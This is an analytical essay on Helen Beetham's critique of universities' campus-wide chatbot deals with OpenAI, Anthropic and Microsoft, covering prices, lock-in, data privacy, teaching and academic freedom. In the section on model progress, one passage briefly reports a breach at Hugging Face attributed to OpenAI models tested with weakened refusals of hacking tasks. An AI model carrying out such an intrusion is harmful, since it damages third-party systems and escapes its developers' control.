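# Helen Beetham on university deals with AI companies

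## What are universities buying from AI companies, and where does Helen Beetham come in?

Helen Beetham is a British researcher and consultant in digital education who writes the newsletter *Imperfect Offerings*. Since 2023 she has argued there that universities are helping AI companies build a market, and that this harms teaching, expertise and independent knowledge. In that time, universities in Britain and the United States have signed contracts that give all their students and staff access to a commercial chatbot. Her charge is commercial capture, meaning that a public institution's choices come to serve its suppliers' interests. How well the charge fits depends a good deal on what these contracts contain and what they cost, and there is little public information about the cost.

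### What the licence contains

ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot run on foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that companies use to build many different products. Anyone can open a free account with these services. An enterprise licence is a contract under which an institution pays for its members' access, with its own security, privacy and administrative terms. The institution may license selected users or give accounts to all students and staff, which is called a campus-wide roll-out. The University of Oxford licensed selected users first and moved to a campus-wide roll-out later. The university's *Buying Generative AI Licences* dates from the first stage, when departments bought licences for particular people after a six-month review in which 250 staff had ChatGPT and another 300 had Microsoft Copilot.

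OpenAI sells universities ChatGPT Edu, and Anthropic sells them Claude for Education. Microsoft has two similarly named products. Copilot Chat is a limited chatbot included in the Microsoft 365 package that many universities already have. Microsoft 365 Copilot costs extra, works inside the Office programs and draws on the organisation's own data.

Universities are partly buying capacity. The University of Kent's *Free ChatGPT Edu access coming soon for all students!* lists higher usage limits than the free service, more capable models and a larger context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once. The London School of Economics (LSE) gives each Claude user a window of 500,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), or a few hundred thousand English words, according to its *Anthropic's Claude for Education*.

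The rest of what universities buy is mostly control over who uses the tools and how. Members log in with the same credentials they use for university email (single sign-on), so the university decides who has an account and when it ends. Administrators can also restrict what people do with it. According to the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT Edu*, users cannot share the custom chatbots they build with anyone outside the university's workspace. Oxford's AI Governance Group reviews new features and agents as the companies release them.

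The contract term that universities advertise most is the company's promise not to train its models on what users type or upload. Toronto presents this as the key difference even from ChatGPT Plus, a paid personal subscription. But the promise does not make everything users enter fully private. The University of Oxford tells students in its *GenAI FAQs for students*, last updated in September 2026, that a few people at OpenAI can review specific content where there seems to be a risk of physical harm, and that the university may require a record of their prompts in certain investigations. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft can also access these students' names and departmental email addresses, even if the students never activate an account. LSE forbids users to put personal, operational or confidential data into Claude, despite the enterprise terms. Whether such promises are enough is a question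 about data and academic freedom as much as about contracts.

These products are less specific to education than their names imply. Anthropic's version has a mode that LSE says guides students' reasoning instead of simply giving answers. But Martha Lincoln, a professor at San Francisco State University, has called ChatGPT Edu a version of a free chatbot without "any special customization for education". She is too dismissive of the privacy terms and the better models, but her description of the teaching content is harder to fault, since the features that Kent and Toronto list would suit a law firm equally well.

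An Oxford student who moves an existing ChatGPT history into the university workspace cannot export it again, and loses the account on the last day of study. The university advises people who are leaving to copy out what they want to keep. This is a small case of lock-in, dependence on a supplier that makes it hard to leave whatever the product's price or quality. The university itself is less locked in, because it also gives everyone Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, so it could drop one supplier and its members would still have the others. It would still depend on companies of the same kind. In principle, a university could instead use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters it can download and run on its own machines.

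Research partnerships are easy to confuse with licences because companies and universities tend to announce them together. Under a licence, the university is a customer. In a research partnership, the company contributes money, technology or both to work that the university carries out. Oxford has both arrangements with OpenAI. The Bodleian Libraries are using the company's tools in a pilot to digitise out-of-copyright material, and OpenAI is jointly funding a £1 million research programme at the Oxford Martin School on uses and effects of generative AI. The university states that OpenAI has no part in choosing the research and no editorial control over it. However, the committee that chose ChatGPT Edu did so after considering "the offer available through the University's collaboration with OpenAI". No one has shown that the research relationship dictated the purchase, but OpenAI was already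 working with the university when the committee made its choice.

### Four deals and their prices

Oxford's decision is the best documented of the British ones. About 750 academics, research staff, postgraduate researchers and professional staff took part in a year-long pilot. The university's Information and Digital Committee then approved the roll-out of ChatGPT Edu in the summer term of 2025, judging OpenAI's offer the most suitable and the best value for money. The university announced the decision that September in *Oxford becomes first UK university to offer ChatGPT Edu to all staff*. Anne Trefethen, then Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Digital, explained the decision by saying that many staff and students were already using such tools, that the tools could speed up research and make operations more efficient, and that a secure environment would encourage responsible use. The university's Education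 Committee had also raised equal access as a concern.

Two of those reasons, security and equal access, support different policies. If thousands of people are already pasting their material into free chatbots, a university has grounds for offering a safer option to those who want one, even if it doubts that chatbots help anyone learn. Justifying an account for everybody requires the equal-access argument, which assumes that students without a good chatbot are missing something worth having.

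Oxford pays for the accounts from a central fund, and they are free to users. The announcement does not include the price. The arrangement was still running in September 2026.

The University of Manchester went further in January 2026, when it announced a partnership with Microsoft to provide the full Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that costs extra, to 65,000 students and staff. The university's *Leaning into AI and our digital ambition* bases the case on equal access again, and on employers increasingly expecting graduates to be confident users of AI. The university also cited Microsoft's environmental commitments as an important consideration. It planned to complete the roll-out by the summer of 2026 and did not publish the price.

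Oxford's IT department sells Microsoft 365 Copilot to the university's departments and colleges at £26 per user per month, or £312 a year. At that rate, 65,000 licences would cost about £20 million a year. Manchester has presumably negotiated a far lower price because of the size of its order, but nobody outside Manchester and Microsoft can say how much lower.

The LSE deal is older and looser. On 2 April 2025, LSE announced that all its students would have access to Claude from May, with a further 900 licences for academic staff (LSE, 2025). Larry Kramer, the school's president, presented the deal as part of a mission to understand and shape social change, and the school said it would widen access to technology. LSE first described the scheme as a 12-month pilot but now gives its dates as May 2025 to March 2027, which is nearly twice as long. According to *Generative AI*, LSE's current guidance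 for students, Claude is still available, but students must request access.

LSE's arrangement also mixes the two kinds of transaction. To find out how useful Claude is in education, LSE and Anthropic are jointly studying anonymised, aggregated data on how people use it. LSE describes the service as free to its educators, but the school itself may still pay Anthropic. If it does not, Anthropic receives the research, the users and the association with LSE's name, and "buying" is a poor description of the deal.

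Only the fourth deal has a public price. California State University, the largest public university system in the United States, announced an agreement with OpenAI in February 2025 to bring ChatGPT Edu to its 23 campuses. *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) puts the cost at $17 million and the expiry date at 30 June 2026. The university wanted to prepare students and staff for California's changing workforce, and its planning documents describe an "AI-Empowered CSU" with apprenticeships at technology companies. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Meta are part of the same initiative, but the OpenAI contract is its only major financial arrangement to have become public. The university has reportedly since renewed that contract for three years at $13 million a year.

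Cal State's first contract cost $17 million, or about $37 for each of its 460,000 students. It ran for just under 17 months from the February announcement to the expiry date, so it cost about $26 per student per year. The renewal costs about $28. The annual cost has risen slightly, from about $12 million to $13 million, even though the first contract's headline figure was higher. Counting staff, who also have access, would lower the per-person figures a little.

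Cal State pays a little over two dollars a month for each student, while an Oxford department pays £26 a month for one Copilot licence. The comparison is rough because the products differ and Cal State's figure spreads the cost over everyone entitled to an account, including those who never log in. The cost per active user must be higher, perhaps much higher. Still, the comparison shows how cheaply a company may be willing to sell when a university buys for the whole campus. One explanation, from Beetham's economic argument, is that the industry needs the market more than the fee, though ordinary bulk discounting would look much the same from outside.

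The deal was unpopular despite its low price per head. By March 2026 more than 1,600 Cal State faculty, students and alumni had signed a petition against renewal, while the system was closing departments and proposing layoffs after a $144 million budget cut. Local News Matters reported that the original announcement had surprised faculty and students and left them to work out ethical use on their own. Professors similarly told Mills Rodrigo that the training dealt largely with general uses of AI and offered little on the classroom. These complaints concern how a public university spends money and makes decisions, so they would apply even if ChatGPT Edu worked perfectly.

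### Beetham's career and what she has written about

Beetham works in digital education herself. According to the Berliner Gazette's *Helen Beetham*, she has had a leading role since 2004 in programmes run by Jisc, which provides British universities with shared digital services and negotiates with suppliers for them. Her framework of digital capabilities, which sets out the skills staff and students need to work with technology, is widely used in the UK and beyond. She edited *Rethinking Pedagogy for a Digital Age* with Rhona Sharpe, has advised universities in Britain and elsewhere in Europe, in Africa and in Australasia, and has worked for the EU, UNICEF and UNESCO. She has also taught. In late 2023 she wrote about discussing AI writing tools with her students, and the slides for a keynote she gave at Oxford in June 2024 list her affiliation as the University of Manchester.

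Both universities later signed deals of the kind described above. Beetham's keynote, *University learning in an age of 'artificial intelligence'* (Beetham, 2024), covered the broader history of AI as a way of reorganising work and did not discuss procurement. The slides begin with Charles Babbage in 1833 on dividing mental labour into portions that an employer can buy separately, then continue through early AI and the expert systems of the 1980s to the present.

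The same is true of most of her writing on AI. Her main essay, *Artificial intelligence is the opposite of education* (2025), contains her harshest remarks about universities. She calls them complicit in extraction and exploitation, "not least in recent times through their partnerships with the AI industry", and mocks the assurance that enterprise systems are safe because somebody has audited them. Much of the essay concerns data work, the human labour of writing, labelling, ranking, checking and correcting that makes AI systems usable. She names companies freely but no university contract. In a shorter piece for an LSE blog, *How not to talk about AI in education* (2024), she again addresses the whole sector, asking whether universities fail to examine the industry's claims when they adopt its vocabulary.

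Most of the suppliers and deals that Beetham names are not the ones at issue here. In *Marking the Government's homework on public sector AI*, written in the summer of 2025, she goes through the British government's agreements with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI and its contracts with Faculty, a British AI company. Her detailed, hostile account shows that she can read a deal closely when she chooses to. She also mentions the money that AI companies put into doctorates, chairs and partnerships at elite universities, but doesn't identify any of them.

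Beetham's clearest example of a university supplier is Turnitin, whose software checks student work for plagiarism. In *AI literacy and Schrödinger's ethics* (July 2023), she recalled that the company had suddenly added an AI detector to its standard service that April. UCISA, an association for university IT departments, negotiated the right to opt out, and many universities did. Beetham saw this as a brief instance of the collective action she wanted more of. The case involved a detector, though, and no university was buying a chatbot for its students.

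Beetham comes closest to discussing campus licences in *Whose ethics?*, a post from December 2023, and her position there is mixed. Asked what individual teachers could do, she suggested that chatbots might help students to rephrase and rethink a text. Because that text might end up in training data, she would "always suggest using an enterprise version or a closed model if that is available", which is close to Oxford's argument for ChatGPT Edu. But she also worried that big companies would absorb universities' own projects, "in the guise of partnerships perhaps". She wrote the post before any of the four deals existed, and her tone had hardened considerably by 2025.

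Timing partly explains Beetham's silence about particular university contracts. Reletter's directory page *imperfect offerings* listed 52 issues of her newsletter in June 2026, the latest about ten months old. Her last post, on the government's deals, therefore dates from around August 2025, a month before Oxford's announcement and five months before Manchester's. The LSE and first Cal State agreements were public by then, but she discusses neither in the posts described here. Other critics have challenged named university contracts. Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh staff urge university to ditch OpenAI deal* (2026) reported in March that more than 350 people had signed an open letter against Edinburgh's arrangement with OpenAI. Beetham offers a general theory of what the industry wants from universities, but her readers have to apply it to ChatGPT Edu at Oxford or Copilot at Manchester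 themselves.

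## Why does Beetham think these deals serve the companies more than the universities?

In her main essay, Beetham says investors have bet heavily on generative AI knowing that it cannot turn a profit until organisations hand over much of the work of producing knowledge to it. She adds that in financial speculation, picking the right bet matters less than having the power to create the market in which it pays off. Investors rely on everybody else to create this market, and education leaders who insist on adoption are helping to make the bet pay off.

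Beetham argues that universities and employers are locked in once they have reorganised their work around AI, so the companies can expect returns even if the models stop becoming more accurate. The companies charge universities for systems built partly from scholars' own writing, and staff and students then supply more expertise by feeding in documents and correcting mistakes. Meanwhile, the university has less to spend on teachers. If the whole project succeeds, she thinks, expertise and the degrees that certify it will lose their value, so a university that signs a campus-wide deal is paying to undermine its own business.

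Beetham introduces the bet through an analogy with Bayesian probability, which she takes to measure how well a prediction would pay off against rival bets. The analogy is shaky, though her economic argument doesn't depend on it. Bayesian probabilities are degrees of belief, and training a language model means adjusting it to predict text better, without any betting between versions of it.

### Making the market

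Universities did little to get students using chatbots. Larsen, in *Big AI vs academia*, puts student adoption above 90%, and Beetham says that hardly any other group has taken up ChatGPT as thoroughly. In March 2026 OpenAI invited more than 100 university leaders to San Francisco, where much of the discussion was about scaling up AI on campus. Watkins, who attended, points out in *OpenAI's Education Pitch Has a Free Version Problem* that students at these universities were already using free tools that universities cannot control.

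A licence can still turn free users into paying ones, attach them to one brand and make the product respectable. The fees hardly matter to the investors' bet. Swift (2026), in *The moats are still shallow but the stakes are much higher*, puts the biggest data-centre companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at roughly $700 billion. Cal State pays OpenAI $13 million a year, so it would take about 54,000 such contracts to match that spending. If universities are valuable to investors, it must be because graduates and their employers will later spend far more.

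Larsen makes nearly the same argument as Beetham. He expects the world to have invested about $2.9 trillion in new data centres by 2028 and says the companies need organisations to buy chatbots to justify that investment, whatever the effect on learning. He is also the chief executive of Studiosity, which sells universities a writing-feedback service, so he would gain if universities accepted his argument. Neither he nor Beetham shows that graduates keep using their university's chatbot in the workplace, though the market-making argument depends heavily on this. It is plausible, since software companies have offered student discounts for decades in the hope that the same thing will happen with their products.

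In *How the right to education is undermined by AI*, written in May 2025, Beetham goes further and says that OpenAI released ChatGPT intending to capture educational and cultural assets, partly by disrupting education and then moving in to take advantage. She offers no evidence of that intention, but her argument doesn't depend on it, because a company that needs customers has reason to court universities whether or not it set out to disrupt them.

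### Paying for the university's own knowledge

In *After Expertise*, an essay for the Berliner Gazette, Beetham complains that AI companies scrape scholarly writing and then sell it back "at exorbitant rents". Cal State pays a little over two dollars a month per student, which is not exorbitant yet. The university also still has the writing in its library. It is paying for a service that combines its scholars' work with everyone else's and is expensive to run. The fee becomes rent in the economist's sense, income from controlling something scarce, only if the company can charge well above its costs, which depends on how hard it is for customers to leave.

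Beetham draws on what the labour theorist Harry Braverman called the Babbage principle. An employer divides a job into parts, separates the work from the skill of the worker who used to do all of it, and pays skilled rates for as little of the work as possible. In a webinar covered by Universities South Africa's *Who owns AI?* (2025), she traced the idea to Charles Babbage's interest in extracting "intelligence" from workers and transferring it to machines. She thinks language models do the same to professionals. Their writing becomes training data, and other people, many of them graduates on precarious contracts, rank the outputs and write example answers.

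AI companies currently pay for much of this data work, and Beetham argues that they want to pass the cost on to their customers. Users write long prompts and upload their own data. Organisations make themselves "AI ready" by putting their in-house expertise into a form that the system can search and use in its answers (retrieval augmentation). Professionals then spend more time preparing data and checking output, while the IT system absorbs more of the value of their work.

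Campus licences such as ChatGPT Edu complicate this, because the supplier promises not to train its models on what users enter. The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur write in *Up the Stack*, their analysis of the AI business, that businesses have also been wary of letting AI developers train on their data, although they think one well-rewarded customer in each sector could be enough to change this. Meanwhile, conversation histories, document collections and custom chatbots accumulate in the supplier's product, making it more useful to the university and harder to give up. Beetham's worry about capture is better founded for this dependence than for training, and a promise not to train doesn't address it.

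### Where the savings come from

Beetham says in a Pondering AI podcast interview, *The Nature of Learning with Helen Beetham*, that companies selling AI into education can make it profitable only if they "de-skill or replace or accelerate the productivity of teaching staff". In nearly 30 years of working in educational technology, she has rarely seen a promise to save teachers' time lead to anything except pressure to get more students through more quickly.

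The word "only" is too strong. In *After Expertise*, Beetham calls writing student essays one of the AI industry's very few profitable uses, and a student who pays for a chatbot to write an essay has not replaced a teacher. Neither Oxford nor Manchester justified its deal by promising to save money on teaching.

Beetham makes a better version of the argument in her article on the British government's AI plans. She says AI can reduce skilled employment without improving anything, because executives who have spent money on it must find returns somewhere, and cutting staff makes modest gains look bigger. Cal State renewed its OpenAI contract while proposing layoffs, but the contract can explain only a small part of them, since it costs less than a tenth as much per year as the university lost in the budget cut. The risk to jobs would be greater at a university that had already counted savings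 from AI in its staffing plans.

### Pre-automation

Beetham thinks universities keep signing deals that are bad for them because of pre-automation, her word for standardising and measuring work in ways that make it ready to be automated. In the Pondering AI interview, she says people adopt and accept automation when it reaches a system that is already "ripe for it".

Her best example is the automated marking of essays in the United States. The software can score only features of writing that it can model statistically. Teachers begin to mark for those features, and then to value them. Language models trained on huge quantities of the resulting prose learn to write essays that pass, and students imitate the style because it earns a decent mark. The education system was already rewarding this kind of essay before chatbots could write it.

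Beetham finds the same pattern across the university. Academic careers depend on counts of papers and citations. Coursework passes through learning platforms, plagiarism checkers and progress dashboards. Some platforms now also generate lecturers' slides and assignments. In English schools, Beetham says, the reforms of 2010 to 2014 doubled teachers' marking load within three years, and AI companies now offer to relieve them of it.

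This theory explains why a chatbot fits so easily into academic work, but it is less good at explaining which universities buy one. Oxford was the first university in Britain to give everyone ChatGPT Edu, yet it still teaches undergraduates largely in tutorials of two or three students, which are among the least standardised teaching in British higher education. However, its pilot ran among staff and postgraduates, whose work involves many forms and metrics, so the theory may fit the offices and laboratories better than the tutorials. There are also simpler explanations. Larsen thinks some universities buy licences to avoid being called Luddites, and Beetham suspects that many leaders have come to believe no other future is possible.

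### The models did not stall

Beetham made her argument when she thought the technology had little room left to improve. In the Pondering AI interview, given before GPT-5 came out, she said there were many reasons to think the systems would not keep getting better, though companies would build them into more products. She went further in her 2025 essay, writing that Meta's Llama had hit a roadblock, that GPT-4.5 was underwhelming, that errors were increasing and that making models bigger would not help.

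She supported this with what she called a translation of an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, apparently Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In her version, the industry has known since 2020 that gains in accuracy would tail off as computing costs rose steeply, and it expects to make money anyway "because everyone will be locked in". The first half is fair. Ord took OpenAI's own 2020 measurements of test loss, roughly how badly a model predicts text, and defined accuracy as its reciprocal. The computing power required then rises with the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times (2^20) as much. But Beetham added the claim about lock-in, which Ord does not mention. He explains the investment by saying that a system that is slightly better on the technical measure may be worth vastly more in practice, especially if it can do a large share of human work.

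The forecast was wrong. Narayanan and Kapur observe that huge training runs were still producing better models in 2026. Swift gives the alarming example of a security breach that July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged that the attack came from its own models, which it had been testing in a setup that made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Beetham's complaint that the tools are brittle has held up better, because even strong models still make confident mistakes, sometimes on questions people find easy.

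Several of Beetham's conclusions depend on the forecast and lose support without it. Lock-in is no longer needed to explain why investors expect returns, since a product that keeps improving can earn them without it. She also says that data work is growing because the models fail to improve by themselves. That reasoning no longer holds, even if the companies still hire many experts.

Better models strengthen some of Beetham's other conclusions. She warns that a successful AI industry would leave expertise, and the universities that teach it, worth very little, except at a few elite institutions. That threat is much more serious if the models work. A chatbot that gives competent feedback also endangers more teaching jobs than one that gives bad feedback. But the universities' case has improved too. If chatbots are this capable, a student without one is missing something, and equal access is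 a better reason for a campus-wide roll-out now than when Oxford announced its own.

Beetham also predicted that "this is the cheapest AI you will ever use". She reasoned, in her article on the government's plans, that the industry was subsidising its customers to create a lasting market and would eventually have to make a profit. Her forecast has failed badly when measured by what the money buys. Narayanan and Kapur say the price of a token has been falling rapidly and will probably keep falling, and Swift notes that Anthropic's Opus 5 comes close to the company's best model at half the price. A customer's total bill can still rise, because people use more of something when it becomes cheaper and want the newest version. Cal State's bill per student rose slightly at renewal. Carrigan (2026), in *The three structural trends shaping the AI crisis in higher education*, expects pricing models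 to change significantly and advises universities not to lock themselves in until they can see what companies charge after a crash or a stock-market flotation.

### How hard is it to leave?

Narayanan and Kapur disagree with Beetham about the technology, which they expect to be enormously valuable, but they share her suspicion about lock-in. They say the rapid construction of data centres doesn't make economic sense without the promise of lock-in, because the models are too alike. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models of similar quality, and routing software lets a customer replace one with another at almost no cost. When several firms sell the same thing and customers can switch freely, each undercuts the others until the price is close to the cost of producing one more unit, which economists call the Bertrand paradox.

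The companies can escape this by selling products built around the models, which give them more ways to keep customers. Multi-year contracts make leaving expensive. Microsoft can put Copilot into software that an organisation already pays for, so the AI seems to cost nothing extra. Users get used to how one product works, become attached to its manner and may lose the ability to do the task without it. Narayanan and Kapur are unsure how long some of these barriers will last, since experienced buyers will insist on being able to move their data.

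Swift, a lecturer at the Australian National University, doubts that the barriers are high. He estimates that the best closed models have stayed only three to six months ahead of open-weight ones, and he says the software that turns models into agents is even easier to replace than the models. A university that signs an exclusive contract for several years is therefore betting against the trend with money that could pay tutors. But customers have been slow to act on this. On one large commercial service offering many models, open ones account for 29% of usage but less than 4% of spending.

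How hard it is for a university to leave one of these deals probably depends on the product. A standalone chatbot like ChatGPT Edu is fairly easy to replace, and Oxford already gives its members two others. Manchester's Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside the documents and email that the whole university uses, so leaving it could be much harder. Cal State renewed its deal for three years despite the petition, but it could have renewed because it was satisfied as well as because it couldn't leave.

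Beetham also tends not to distinguish dependence on one supplier from dependence on AI in general. A university might be able to change chatbots in a week and still be unable to manage without one, because it had cut staff or because people had lost the skills. That would justify her fears about deskilling, but it would not produce exorbitant rents, because competing suppliers would keep the price down, as they do for many things that a university cannot do without. Her claim about rents requires lock-in to a particular company, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

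### Should the companies pay?

Horst Eidenmüller, a professor of commercial law at Oxford, agrees with Beetham that universities give away more than they realise. In *Wrong Way Round*, which he researched partly with ChatGPT Edu, he argues that a famous university lends an AI company its reputation and gives it a rich testbed. Even if the company never trains on the university's data, it learns where its product fails and how people use it. The university also bears much of the risk. He concludes that the companies should offer deep discounts and in many cases pay the universities.

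Eidenmüller estimates that roughly 31,700 of Oxford's 43,000 or so students and staff might become active users. If each gains $120 to $240 a year in saved time, Oxford gains $4 million to $8 million a year. Oxford's example might also help OpenAI win contracts that bring in tens of millions of dollars in profit over several years. Eidenmüller says that even a small share of this profit would probably exceed Oxford's annual benefit, but he is comparing several years with one. If the extra profit were $50 million over five years and Oxford deserved credit for a fifth of it, the part due to Oxford would be $2 million a year, half of his lowest estimate of Oxford's gain.

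He also assumes that the two sides need each other equally and so should split the gains equally. But OpenAI could have found another prestigious university, and Oxford could have chosen another supplier. The endorsement must also lose value as more universities give it. Oxford could perhaps have asked for payment in 2025, but an endorsement from a less famous university that signs up after dozens of others is worth little.

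His bargaining advice is sounder than his calculations. Universities can threaten to move to a rival or to open-weight models, limit AI to low-risk uses, or walk away publicly, and he calls switching "costly, but certainly not implausible". These threats all work better if Beetham is wrong about lock-in. Cal State's price suggests that large buyers already get something like the discount he wants.

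Eidenmüller supports the deals but objects to their financial terms. Paying universities would not answer Beetham's objection and could strengthen it, because a university that earned money from a chatbot's success would have more reason to promote it and less reason to publish bad news about it. In her May 2025 post, Beetham wants educators to refuse all partnerships with the industry.

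## What does she fear for data, teaching and academic freedom?

Beetham would worry about the people who use a university's chatbot even if the university got it for free or earned money from it. Some of these worries are older than ChatGPT. In February 2022, almost ten months before OpenAI released it, she and seven colleagues in Britain, Canada, South Africa and the United States published a paper on how universities monitor their students and staff.

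Beetham, Collier and colleagues (2022), in *Surveillance Practices, Risks and Responses in the Post Pandemic University*, argue that universities have moved from buying software to renting it and have lost much of their ability to run their own. Universities' purchasing procedures do not or cannot examine suppliers' data policies thoroughly. When a private equity firm bought the company behind Canvas, a learning platform, many people were surprised at how much data the platform had collected about students and staff.

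At one unnamed university in the paper, students who need an extension must enter the reason, such as a dying spouse or a child's mental illness, into a platform run by an outside company. One faculty has begun using the resulting statistics to challenge lecturers whose students get too many extensions. In this case the university itself misuses the information, and no promise from the supplier would have prevented that.

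The paper is more moderate than Beetham's later essays. She and her co-authors accept that monitoring is not always oppressive and that some analysis of student data helps students stay enrolled and succeed. They also report that most students are relaxed about privacy. Wilson (2026), one of the co-authors, says that universities' capacity for surveillance has expanded significantly in recent years, partly through AI tools, but most research on it takes a Western perspective.

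### What a promise not to train covers

Beetham warned in her 2024 piece for the LSE blog that companies can scrape users' prompts for training. Campus contracts usually address this by forbidding the supplier to train its models on what people type. LSE has this guarantee from Anthropic, and the University of New South Wales has terms that also prohibit disclosing prompts, according to InnovationAus' *UNSW inks enterprise deal with OpenAI*.

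She has tried to get such a promise for herself. In the Pondering AI interview, she described a dispute with an unnamed platform she had used for many years. She wanted to opt out of its AI functions and to get a guarantee that none of her data would train future models. After many emails, she expected to fail, mainly because of the guarantee. LSE students get that guarantee without having to ask, because an institution can negotiate terms that an individual customer cannot. Her story is a fairly good argument for enterprise licences, though they don't help people who want the AI functions removed altogether.

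Universities make a similar argument. The University of Oxford urged staff who were paying for their own ChatGPT accounts to switch to a university-managed one, for better privacy and compliance with its data policies. But a managed account protects only the people who use it. The best evidence on how many do comes from Cal State.

In autumn 2025, researchers at San Diego State University surveyed students and employees across the California State University system, with support from the system's central administration. California State University's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026) summarises the answers of 80,626 students, 6,085 faculty and 7,349 other staff. About 17% of the system's roughly 470,000 students took part. Participation was voluntary, and the university warns that the results may not represent everyone. San Diego State University's *AI Survey* reports 16,396 respondents, which suggests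 that this one campus supplied more than a sixth of the total.

About 84% of the students who responded used ChatGPT, but only around a quarter said they accessed AI tools through their institution, compared with more than half of faculty and 68% of staff. Months after Cal State began paying for accounts for everyone, most of these students were apparently still using accounts that its contract did not cover, and the security argument for the deal holds only for people who switch to the ones it does.

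Universities also vouch for the systems they do control, and Beetham mocks them for calling these safe and ethical because they "absolutely 100% have audited that". Eidenmüller notes that Oxford did put ChatGPT Edu through its security assessment for outside suppliers. Such an assessment can examine where data goes and who can read it, but it can't show how the model reaches an answer, or what went into its training if the company keeps that secret. A university can honestly call a system that passes secure, but "ethical" is a much larger claim, and Beetham's sarcasm is fair when universities treat the two as the same.

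Staff and students may still be doing unpaid data work. Beetham says users must endlessly check and correct what the models produce, and LSE does make its users responsible for evaluating Claude's output. The corrections don't go into the next model, but the work still takes up the university's time, and it may be getting harder. In an interview with Vidal in *AI Can Fail You*, Beetham says users can check an output only by comparing it with other sources, which are themselves filling up with AI-generated text.

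Her clearest example of data being deliberately put into AI comes from schools. She told Pondering AI that the British government had issued a contract for a pool of data based on the national curriculum, including anonymised records from generations of pupils. As a parent governor, she had seen how many hours teachers spent compiling such records. She thinks developers need these records because curriculum content alone won't make a system respond to a child as a teacher would. She admits that the system can produce a good lesson plan, but thinks people then credit the machine with work that teachers did.

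Anonymising the records protects the pupils but doesn't address this complaint about the teachers. If the pool leads to better teaching materials, though, pupils will benefit from records that might otherwise have gone unused. The example also has limited relevance to campus licences, which generally forbid using members' data this way.

### What students lose

Beetham's main worry about teaching is what she calls the expertise paradox. An expert who uses a chatbot can see which shortcuts are safe, notice errors and think of new uses. Students cannot do these things reliably, and if they rush to finish a task, they may skip the difficult work that the lecturer wanted them to do. Lecturers find this hard to notice because the same tools may work well for them.

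Beetham told Vidal, whose company sells AI tools to teachers, that students are less and less willing to say what they think, since a chatbot can always give them a safe answer. Marking has also become harder for teachers who care about it, because they must work out which parts of a partly generated essay are the student's own work. Martha Lincoln, the San Francisco State professor who dismissed ChatGPT Edu as a rebranded free chatbot, has the same problem. She told the Los Angeles Times that she reads students' work for signs of AI and has redesigned many of her assignments, partly by using in-class exams (*A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses*, 2026).

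Beetham doesn't want universities to respond with detection software. In *Whose ethics?*, she says that teachers who claim to detect AI reliably are lying to students, and that teachers who ban it are asking students to lie to them. In 2022, she and her co-authors made a similar point about plagiarism checkers, arguing that software that treats every student as a likely cheat makes teaching more adversarial, which may encourage cheating.

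The Cal State students viewed AI's effect on their learning more favourably. Some 64% said it was positive, although 65% were sceptical about AI in education. Among faculty, 56% reported a positive effect on their teaching and research, and 52% reported a negative one. These were separate questions, so at least 8% must have said yes to both.

These figures don't support Beetham's claim, but they don't refute it either, because a student who has skipped the hard part of a task may well feel that the chatbot helped. Testing her claim would require comparing how well students perform unaided after studying with the chatbot and after studying without it. She told Vidal that "paper after research paper" had found poor retention and exam performance among people who use AI for significant tasks, but she didn't name any of the papers.

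### Who is responsible for ethical use?

University guidance on AI mostly tells individuals how to behave. Times Higher Education reports that students and staff at Edinburgh must read and agree to the university's AI guidelines before using its platforms. Beetham asks how anyone can meet the usual demand to be "ethical, responsible, critical" when AI answers appear at the top of search results and email programs offer to write people's messages. A student can't choose the university's supplier, see a model's training data or reduce the energy it uses. She thinks universities, colleges and the AI companies should be responsible for these things.

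In *Whose ethics?*, she argues that universities and their regulators are mainly responsible for providing an ethical environment. She cites the EU's AI Act, which she says classifies all AI systems in education as high risk. The Act in fact lists only certain educational uses, such as deciding admissions, marking and monitoring exams. A general chatbot for drafting and study doesn't automatically fall under these rules, so the Act supports her argument less than she supposes.

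The philosopher Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, has a different worry. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), he argues that people who blame AI can overlook their own part in how it behaves and what it values. He is not replying to Beetham, and she doesn't excuse users altogether. It is sensible to divide responsibility according to who controls what. Someone who pastes a colleague's confidential report into a chatbot is to blame for that, but the university chooses the supplier, and students aren't responsible for that choice however carefully they use the chatbot.

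At Cal State, 18% of faculty respondents forbid AI, 22% discourage it, 28% are neutral, 19% encourage it and 6% require it. A student may therefore face opposite rules in the same week. The university seems to be leaving staff to sort out the consequences of its purchase, but those staff are also using their freedom to decide how to teach. A single rule set centrally would be clearer for students, though it would override many of the teachers who share Beetham's doubts.

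### Academic freedom

Beetham's main essay approaches academic freedom indirectly, through scholars' ability to question what they are told. Scholarly methods can fail, she says, but other scholars can review them and try to repeat the results. She thinks generative models don't allow this because their inferences can't be replicated, tracing even a fraction of their structure is laborious and imprecise, and companies are secretive about their data. She regards a model's step-by-step reasoning as a plausible story about the answer, not a guide to how the model reached it.

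Some results can be checked anyway. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how the model found it, and a programmer can test code. But checking a summary of 200 articles properly means reading the articles. Beetham overstates the problem of replication, because researchers can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model and run it again under the same settings. Her objection is strongest for hosted products that the supplier can change, which are what most universities are buying.

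She also says there are "personal costs to speaking up" against the future that education leaders have accepted. The essay has no examples, but in the 2022 paper Beetham and her co-authors report that a company that monitors online exams sued a learning technologist at a Canadian university and sent a takedown notice to a student in the United States. They describe a chilling effect on researchers who study such products. They also quote a university employee without guaranteed academic freedom who wonders what losing the job would achieve if the technology arrived anyway. These cases justify concern about suppliers in general, but Beetham doesn't accuse OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft of treating a campus critic this way.

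Others make the stronger claim that using corporate systems itself discourages speech. In *It's Time to Zoom Out*, Sharma, Feng and colleagues worry that surveillance by technology companies stifles dissent because staff and students can't predict where their words will end up. They give no example of this happening, but the mechanism is plausible. Oxford, for instance, may ask for students' prompts in an investigation, so someone drafting a complaint about the university might reasonably prefer to do it elsewhere.

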